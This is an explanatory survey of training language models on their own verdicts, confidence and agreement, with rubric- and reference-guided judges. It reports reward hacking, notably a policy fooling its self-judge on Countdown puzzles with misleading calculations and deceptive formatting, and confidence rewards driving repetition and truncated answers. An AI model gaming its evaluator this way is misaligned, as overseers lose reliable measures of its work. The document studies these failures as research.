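Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown puzzles, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge received the puzzle and the part of the output marked as the answer, but no reference solution. It also didn't see the surrounding explanation, which might have led it to accept a mistake. It replied "correct" or "incorrect", and they used GRPO to train the policy on these verdicts. A formal checker also marked every answer, but the training did not use its marks.

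The team tried four judging prompts, ranging from a simple request to explicit instructions meant to block loopholes. All four worked at first, with the judge rejecting nearly every wrong answer. As training went on, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted under three of the prompts by using misleading calculations and deceptive formatting. The judge's rewards then diverged from the true scores, and performance fell. The most explicit prompt kept working, and the self-judged model trained with it gained about 20% over its starting level, about as much as a model trained with the formal checker. The two training curves also had a similar shape.

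That run is some of the clearest evidence for self-evaluation, because the self-judge nearly matched the formal checker it was compared with. But the team used the same checker to see which prompts were failing, and reached the successful prompt by revising it to reduce false positives. In a field without such a checker, it would be much harder to tell a prompt that worked from one that the policy had learned to exploit.

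Integration is another subject where checking is much easier than solving. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but differentiating the answer shows whether it's right, and differentiation follows routine rules. On a set of simple integrals, Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own answers with false-positive and false-negative rates of around 10% each. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, though some of the answers counted as false positives were probably right but in a format that the checker couldn't parse. The policy kept improving despite the errors.

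Training can still work when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the average update still favours right answers, though less strongly than with perfect verdicts. This holds as long as the errors are roughly random. If the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the policy can get full reward by producing that kind, as it did with the three weaker Countdown prompts.

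For a harder test, Simonds and colleagues used the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest in which most entrants score between 15% and 30% on the qualifier. Qwen 2.5 7B generated 9,000 practice problems by varying existing ones, solved them, and trained on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself. It scored 43% on the exam, which the team reports as an 8% improvement over the base model. They note that this beats GPT-4o's 42%, but one percentage point is a fifth of a question on a 20-problem exam. Progress then stopped, probably because the judge couldn't improve.

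Another run used GPT-4o as the judge, so it wasn't self-evaluation. The policy, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, improved from 50% to 67% on the exam. GPT-4o scores only 42%, so a judge can help train a model that already outscores it. GPT-4o was also much harder to fool than the small judge, however the prompt was worded. Simonds and colleagues hope that judges will keep getting more reliable as models advance, but they leave open whether policies will get better at exploiting them even faster.

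An external check did somewhat better. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had trained the same kind of model for the same exam with a program that tested answers numerically, and the model's score rose from 50% to 73%, enough to qualify. The six-point difference may overstate the disadvantage of using a judge, because the run with GPT-4o was still improving when the team stopped it to save money.

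### From critiques to proofs

A critique is easier for other people to check than a bare verdict, because it names a specific flaw that they can look for in the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques written by a model would help people evaluate answers. People who could read the critiques found more flaws and rated the answers lower. Most of the flaws they reported drew on one of the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found a greater number of serious ones. The model had learned to write critiques from the same group of people it was helping, so it seems to have made them more thorough at a task they could already do.

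Shao and colleagues used critiques to train a model to write mathematical proofs. Their verifier reads a problem, a proof and a general grading rubric, but no reference solution. It lists the issues it finds, then scores the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

Human experts provided the basis for this skill. The team collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a random sample of them. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning with the reward

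1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier that gives a score of 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 earns half the reward. It earns nothing if it doesn't follow the required format.

This reward left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. To close it, experts also graded the verifier's critiques on whether the flaws were real and whether they justified the score. The team used those grades to train a "meta-verifier", which checks critiques, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the meta-verifier was also used in training, the improvement may partly reflect critiques that were tailored to score well with it.

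The next step was to train a model to write proofs, starting from the verifier's weights. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find mistakes. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The model writes a proof and then a critique of it with a score, and it receives

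R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's score for its own proof, and m is the quality of its critique. The table gives some results for a critique of full quality (m = 1).

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
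| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the model always earns a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. A good proof earns even more, so the best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before finishing. Yuan and colleagues' model had no comparable incentive to judge itself accurately, because its scores only determined which answers it would train on.

As the proofs improved, their remaining mistakes became harder for experts to find, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examines each proof many times. Whenever it reports a flaw, the system runs several meta-verifications and accepts the report if a majority confirm it. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score among them, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifications confirm no flaws, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. The method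 assumes that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it, just as checking an answer is assumed to be easier than producing one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with experts' judgements.

The final model wrote proofs and checked them itself. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120,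 while the best human score was 90.

Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's opinion of its own work. They also give some indication of how accurate that opinion was. The proofs that fully solved their problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and when a proof fell short, the model had usually identified a real flaw in it.

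## The case for rewarding confidence and agreement

When a model judges its own answers, its verdicts may be wrong or open to manipulation. Intrinsic rewards need no verdict, because they measure the model's confidence in an answer or count how often its answers to the same question agree. Either number can serve as the reward if correct answers tend to be the ones the model is confident in or gives most often.

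*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models are less confident on unfamiliar tasks and that confidence helps to pick out the better of several answers. The argument for rewarding agreement is that a question usually has many wrong answers but only one right one, so correct solutions should agree more often than mistaken ones. The bat-and-ball puzzle is an exception because many people, and some models, make the same mistake.

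These rewards also add little computation. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, so the only extra step is to take a vote among them, and the model computes its token probabilities anyway.

### Five ways to score without a verdict

In the formulas below, an answer has T tokens, πₜ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position t, and πₜ(yₜ) is the probability of yₜ, the token it generated there.

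| Reward | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent in the group, otherwise 0 | Agreement with other samples |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ) | Distributions far from uniform |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(πₜ) | Little uncertainty at each position |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ πₜ(yₜ) | Answers the model was likely to write |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log πₜ(yₜ) | The same, adjusted for length |

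The entropy H is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. The minus sign turns low entropy into a high reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Self-certainty uses it to compare the model's predictions with U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

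The majority vote needs final answers that software can compare. This suits mathematics but is harder to apply to code, because two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common. The other rewards work on any text.

### Early results close to training on true labels

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without giving them the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers. The method used the most frequent answer as the label and trained the model on 32 of the 64. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a broader set of maths problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, and its training curve stayed close to that of a model trained on the true answers to the same problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score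 fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

On AIME, the majority vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the eight answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle had been 10, 10, 15, 20, 50, 55, 95 and 100 cents. The vote picks 10 cents, which is wrong, but the other six answers are also wrong and get 0, so six of the eight rewards are correct. In the original example, with five answers of 10 cents and three of 5 cents, all eight rewards are wrong.

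The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because when the vote is wrong, every answer that earns a 1 is wrong too, and the update on that question favours a mistake. These updates do less harm when the answers are scattered, but the improvement has to come from questions where the vote is right, or from something that carries over between questions.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and compared the result with GRPO using the true answers and GRPO using the most frequent answers.

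| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most frequent answers | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models rewarded for self-certainty scored within about three points of models rewarded for matching the true answers in maths, and did better on code, which neither group had trained on. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole answer instead of only its final result. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports improvements from an entropy reward, on maths and science questions and across several model families and sizes.

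Some of these gains came from fixing the form of the answers. In the Intuitor experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It had been producing repetitive text and could learn to stop, whereas a model can't learn grade-school arithmetic from its own confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* likewise attributes its largest gains to maths models that scored near zero at first because they struggled to follow instructions. Form probably doesn't explain all the gains, since Qwen3-8B, which was already trained to follow instructions, went from 26.9% to 46.7% on AIME with TTRL.

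### Why the most common answer takes over

He and colleagues worked out what these rewards do when training continues. Their derivation starts from the usual objective in this kind of training, which is to raise the average reward without moving too far from an anchor policy:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ πₖ)

Here πₖ is the policy at round k, and β sets the price of moving away from it. A standard result gives the policy that maximises this objective:

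π*(y) = πₖ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Under the majority vote, this multiplies the majority answers by e^(1/β) and the others by 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new share is

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Another way to put this is that every round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). In the eight-answer example, the wrong answer of 10 cents has a share of 0.625, so its odds are 5 to 3. With β = 1, each full round multiplies them by about 2.72:

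| Round | Share of "10 cents" | Share of "5 cents" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If five of the eight answers had been right, the same numbers would show the model moving towards the truth. Training concentrates the policy on the outputs that were already most likely, whether or not they are correct, which He and colleagues call sharpening.

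Real training takes one gradient step per round and covers only part of the distance from p to p*. He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the most frequent answer stays the same throughout, which is more likely when each vote uses many samples. The second is that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to p*. Otherwise, the share could rise by ever smaller amounts and stop short of 1. The final policy gives only the original majority answer, though it may still reach it by different lines of reasoning.

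They checked the assumptions on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The most frequent answer to each problem stayed the same throughout training. Its share of the samples started at only 7% to 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached at least 98.5% by step 50.

The compounding in the table depends on moving the anchor to the current policy after every round. If the anchor stayed at the starting model, β = 1 would keep the share at 0.82. But the penalties used in practice are much weaker. He and colleagues tried β = 0.005 with a fixed anchor, which makes e^(1/β) equal to e²⁰⁰, so the optimal share is practically 1 even without compounding. This may be why the penalty delayed the decline of the majority-vote model by only about 40 steps. Most of their runs had no penalty.

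The proof covers majority voting. He et al. sketch a similar argument for rewards that rise with the model's own probability for an answer. The preferred answer gets a higher reward, so it becomes more probable, which preserves or increases its advantage. Self-certainty doesn't quite fit this argument, because an unlikely answer can also contain positions where the model had a strong preference, but rewarding it still pushes the model towards sharply peaked predictions.

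### Rise and fall

In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on about 17,000 maths problems, with eight answers to each. At first, training on the majority answer matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, since a model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer.

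He and colleagues then changed the sampling temperature (which controls how varied the answers are), the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of answers per question, for five rewards. Models trained under nearly all the settings eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Self-certainty was a partial exception, as training with it stayed stable in several settings but also brought less improvement.

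Models collapsed sooner when trained with more votes per question. Those trained with 32 answers per question collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with 8 or fewer did not collapse during a full pass over the data. A larger sample identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right.

The rewards failed in different ways:

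- Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually.
- Sequence probability led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model can predict it with near certainty, so repeating it raises the average.

These patterns can change from one setting to another, even when the formula stays the same. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team that included two people who had worked on Intuitor, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards. With each reward, average answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while a model rewarded for passing test cases still wrote about 5,300. Self-certainty, among the gentlest rewards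 in mathematics, declined the most here.

Confidence rewards also produced early gains in code. The entropy reward peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, higher than the 15.4% that training with test cases had reached by step 100. But the gains didn't last, and the self-certainty model had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Training on confidence first and then switching to test cases gave no significant improvement over using test cases from the start. Jin and colleagues recommend focusing on obtaining checkable rewards, or else using confidence only early in training.

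### Small datasets and single problems

To see whether training corrected mistakes or only reinforced the model's existing preferences, He and colleagues trained on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its existing answer, whether right or wrong.

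This seems to conflict with a result for TTRL. He and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.1% on a competition test after TTRL, while a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the starting model scored 50.8%. If training only made the model give its original majority answers more often, it could never score higher than that vote, so the majority answer to some questions must have changed.

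This is probably because training on one question changes the model's answers to others. He et al. trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model kept getting those problems wrong, but it learned to solve two others that it had previously failed and hadn't trained on. The theorem doesn't account for this transfer because it treats each question separately and assumes that its majority answer never changes.

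Stability also depended heavily on the number of training problems. When He and colleagues trained models on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, those trained on 128 or fewer stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the model's answers soon agreed with one another completely, but it kept its performance on other tests. Accuracy on the AIME and AMC competition tests rose even when the 32 problems were chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on almost all of them.

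Their explanation is that a small set lets the model memorise a few answers without changing much else. In line with this, the policy trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the starting model as the one trained on 32. They conclude that confidence and agreement are safe rewards for adapting a model to a small test set, which is how Zuo and colleagues used them. A run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also improved without collapsing. But if the scores rise even when the labels are almost all wrong, the gains can't come from learning the right answers to the training problems. The model may instead be getting better at finishing its answers or using skills it already had.

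Models also collapsed at very different times. He and colleagues propose using this timing to predict which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards are correct. In a deliberately harsh setting, three of seven models collapsed by step 22, and the other four lasted between 112 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer gained more when trained on true answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true answers.

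He and colleagues say the test needs no true labels. The training needs none, but their formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the one the true answer would have given. Measuring the collapse step as they define it therefore seems to require labels, though perhaps fewer of them. The sample of seven models is also small.

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the timing of collapse may be quite different for the largest models. The limited evidence on size is mixed. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8-billion-parameter version of another model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion version. But Zuo and colleagues got large gains from a 32-billion-parameter model, though only on small test sets.

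### A proof that self-reward converges

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated self-reward is stable and argue that it can overcome a poor starting model.

The reward in the proof is the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own response. In each round, the model generates n pairs of responses, and a DPO-style update moves it towards the ones to which it assigns higher probability. The updated model then supplies the rewards for the next round.

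They describe the starting point with a "policy condition number", κ₀. For each question, it takes the model's single most likely response, y*, and divides 1 by its probability. κ₀ is the average over questions. If the most likely response to every question has a probability of 1%, κ₀ is 100. After T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they show that

P[ π_T(y*) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

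The left side is the share of questions on which the final model is still uncertain, meaning its most likely response has probability at most 1 − δ. The right side shrinks as n grows, and the part that depends on κ₀ also shrinks with each round.

The proof makes three main assumptions. The set of models that training can reach must include the best policy for the objective. The model's most likely response must have a probability of at least c on every question and in every round. Its log-probability must also exceed that of the second most likely response by a margin γ.

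The guarantee of escaping a poor start is weaker than it sounds, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Since c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the part of the bound that shrinks with more rounds is never larger than the part that remains.

More importantly, y* is the response to which the model gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. In this theorem, a "poor" starting model is one that spreads its probability thinly, and "success" means that the probability has become concentrated on y*. In the bat-and-ball example, suppose the model has just two possible responses, "10 cents" with probability 0.625 and "5 cents" with 0.375. If the drift penalty has a weight of 1, rewarding log-probability squares the odds in each round. The probability of the wrong answer, "10 cents", then rises to 0.74, 0.89 and 0.98, which meets the theorem's definition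 of success.

The two papers agree about the process. Fu and colleagues show that the model becomes consistent with itself, and He and colleagues show which answer it settles on. For that answer to be correct, the model must have favoured the correct answer before training, or training on other questions must lead it to do so. Neither proof shows that one of these conditions holds.

### When the favourite is wrong

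*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a majority vote can be wrong. The most common answer in the sample may not be the model's most probable answer, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples helps only with the first problem.

Their analysis assumes two possible answers and m independent samples, where m is odd. If the model gives the right answer with probability ½ − g, then the vote is wrong with probability at least

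1 − e^(−2mg²)

For a model that solves the bat-and-ball puzzle three times in eight, g is 0.125. A vote over 65 samples then has at least an 87% chance of being wrong, and one over 257 samples at least a 99.9% chance. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that gives less weight to doubtful votes. It matched or beat the strongest comparable method in 24 of 30 tests, but it addresses only the sampling problem. A confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that telling them apart generally requires outside supervision.

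Running code can provide some of that supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. It uses a tool to check answers before they count. Having several models vote on one another's answers can also bring in outside information, provided the models don't make the same mistakes.

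*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer is less likely to be right on complex reasoning problems. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately and saw smaller gains as difficulty increased, from 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest.

Confidence is also a fairly weak guide to correctness. Miao and colleagues measured how often a right answer had lower entropy than a wrong one. Averaged over five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the figure was 65% in mathematics and 57% on reasoning questions, compared with 50% for guessing. These comparisons mix answers to different questions, so some of the signal may come from models being less sure of harder questions. That part of the signal does not help GRPO, which only compares answers to the same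 question.

### Putting the verdict back

He and colleagues also compared confidence with self-judgement directly. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, the task on which Simonds and colleagues had earlier tested a self-judge. They rewarded one version for average log-probability and prompted another to judge its own answers by checking the numbers and working out the result. As a benchmark, they trained a third on the true reward from a program.

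Both models reached higher accuracy with self-judgement than with confidence. The judge's verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, when the policy seemed to be exploiting the judge's mistakes, but they then recovered while the true reward kept rising. He and colleagues class self-judgement as an external reward because it relies on a separate calculation, even though the same model performs it. This calculation can reject an expression that the model was confident about, whereas a confidence reward has no step for doing so.

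The judge still had to be able to follow its instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. The instruction-tuned version worked with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

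## The case for guiding the model's judgement with references and rubrics

Many different essays, summaries or pieces of advice can serve the same request equally well, so matching rules and majority votes are of little use. The model can still judge its answers unaided, but then it applies only the standards it already has. Giving it a reference (an example of a good answer) or a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain) guides its judgement but still leaves the verdict to the model. A reference can be useful even when it isn't the only right answer. For example, a sound summary of an article shows which facts matter, which makes it easier to notice that another summary has left one out.

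### References as examples

Shi and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps a model judge. They took 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. The pairs covered general instructions, chat and summaries written to specific instructions. In one dataset, the worse answers were adversarial; they had an engaging tone or neat formatting but didn't follow the instruction. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged each pair in both orders. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references.

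| What the judge received | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| An existing basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| An existing prompt with a reference the judge wrote itself | 73.3% |
| The same prompt with GPT-4o's reference | 74.0% |
| The team's own prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| The team's prompt to pick the answer more like GPT-4o's reference | 77.7% |
| The team's guided prompt with GPT-4o's reference | 79.1% |

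Replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added only 0.7 points, so a better reference did little by itself. The guided prompt also directs the judge to check each answer's facts against the reference, work out how the reference fulfils the instruction, and see which answer comes closer to doing the same. With the same references, this raised accuracy by another five points. The paper's headline improvement of 6.8 points is over the basic prompt, but the 5.4-point improvement over the team's own reference-free prompt is a fairer measure of what the reference adds.

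Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o scored 87.6% with the guided prompt and references it had written itself, compared with 86.8% with no reference. On open tasks like these, a reference seems to add little when the judge could have written it, though questions of fact may be different.

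Better references can still help strong judges. An expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial dataset without seeing the answers being compared, and GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. The team chose these 23 cases because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its score on them could hardly fall. But three other judges also gained almost two points each, though they may have struggled with many of the same cases.

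One instruction in the guided prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference. This makes sense for factual answers but is harder to defend for open tasks such as giving advice, where a good response may well include something the reference missed.

### Training a model with a reference-guided self-judge

Shi and colleagues then used the guided prompt for self-training. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model than the two they trained, wrote references for 60,000 prompts at a cost of about $40. Each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five answers to each prompt, and a frozen copy of the model compared the answers using the reference. The team then trained the model with DPO on the best and worst answers. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the reference-free prompt. The table gives length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval (AE) and scores on Arena-Hard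 (AH).

| Stage | Llama 3 8B, AE | Llama 3 8B, AH | Qwen2.5 7B, AE | Qwen2.5 7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judged without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Or self-judged with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Showing the judge a reference added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The resulting models did about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, a separate reward model that needs preference labels. References helped both Llama and Qwen substantially in coding and mathematics. On creative tasks they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less, which is a little disappointing for a method aimed at open-ended work.

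An obvious objection is that this is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's outputs, and much of it certainly is. Of the 48 points that Llama gained on AlpacaEval, 29 came from imitating DeepSeek-V3, 14 from judging its own answers and fewer than 6 from seeing references while judging. Those last few points can't come from the imitation stage, because both self-judged versions went through it. They may still be distillation, since the judge favours answers that resemble DeepSeek-V3's. The "reference-free" version had also already trained on all 60,000 references.

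The team repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, to test how much the source matters. Guided judging still scored higher than judging without references, with 44.4 against 42.6 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 against 41.7 on Arena-Hard. But the AlpacaEval score had been 73.1 with DeepSeek-V3's references, so on that benchmark which model wrote the references mattered far more than whether the judge saw them. The 16.6-point advantage on Arena-Hard is also partly due to a poor comparison run, because judging without references added only 1.0 point here, compared with 11.6 in the main experiment.

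GPT-4o-mini is probably still a better writer than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so this test doesn't rule out distillation. A smaller test, which measured judging without any training, comes closer to ruling it out. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy as a judge rose from 71.0% to 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B, an older and weaker model, and to 73.5% with references from GPT-4o. At least for that judge, most of the benefit didn't require a stronger model. For Llama 3.1 70B, Tulu's references made almost no difference.

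A second objection is that other models graded the benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo graded AlpacaEval and GPT-4o graded Arena-Hard, in both cases by comparing answers with GPT-4's. If these graders give higher scores to the style of large commercial models, a model could raise its score by learning that style from the references. The length adjustment removes only one such bias. The human-labelled datasets give good evidence that references make judges agree more with people, but the evidence that references produce better models comes entirely from grading by other models.

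### Turning references into rubrics

A reference mixes essential points with incidental ones, and the judge has to tell them apart each time it grades an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated them in advance, once per question. They gave a strong model the question and its reference answer and had it write a rubric, usually of seven or eight criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own and carry a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. A pitfall is a likely mistake the answer should avoid.

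The reward is a weighted average of a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on these criteria:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. If the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer", the formula reduces to the reward from a matching rule.

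One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but correcting too quickly is risky, so the reference recommends about 150 mEq at first. The table shows how two imagined answers score under the team's rubric and weights. The first calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, with no warning, while the second recommends about 150 mEq without explaining why.

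| Criterion | Weight | "Give 780", with working | "Give about 150", no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 (important) | No | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 (optional) | No | No |
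| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 (pitfall) | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 | 1.9/5.3 = 0.36 |

The answer with the unsafe dose gets the higher reward. An answer with both the right dose and the working would score higher than either, but if the group contains only these two kinds, training will favour the unsafe one. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights hard to tune and sometimes brittle. In their alternative, the judge receives the whole rubric with its labels and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, though it is less clear how the judge arrives at the number.

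They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their results concern rubrics in general, not self-evaluation. One set of experiments used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained the models on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating of the answer | 23.9% |
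| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Training the model to imitate the expert answers gave only 20.4%, so the references were more useful for scoring answers than as text to copy. Breaking the judgement into criteria also helped a great deal, even without a reference. A rubric from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family as the policy, gave 31.9% with no reference, about the same as rating answers directly against one. This suggests that models may be able to supply their own criteria. However, in the team's main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics written for each question.

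HealthBench favours this method because it also grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader in the test. A policy that had learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score well on both. On GPQA, which has multiple-choice questions with known answers, rubrics still beat direct rating, but by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench, and their advantage over rating against a reference was small.

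A judge can also misread an answer even when it has a rubric. In an example from *MetaRubric* (2026), a criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. Within a GRPO group, one such error changes the advantage of every answer. A judge with a rubric may also still favour its own answers.

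### Learning to judge where the verdict is checkable

References and rubrics guide a judge without changing it. Another approach is to train the judge on cases where the right verdict is known, then use it on cases where the verdict is unknown.

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write and judge in the same GRPO run. The training data has three parts. For maths and coding problems, a rule checks the model's answer. For questions with several ranked answers, the model scores the answers and earns a reward based on how well its scores reproduce the ranking. For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers and scores them all in a single prompt, and those scores become the rewards. The open-ended part starts after 100 steps, once the model has had some practice at judging.

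The reward for reproducing a ranking is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If the model ranks three answers and reverses one of the three pairs, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A perfect ranking gives a τ of 1, and a completely reversed ranking gives −1.

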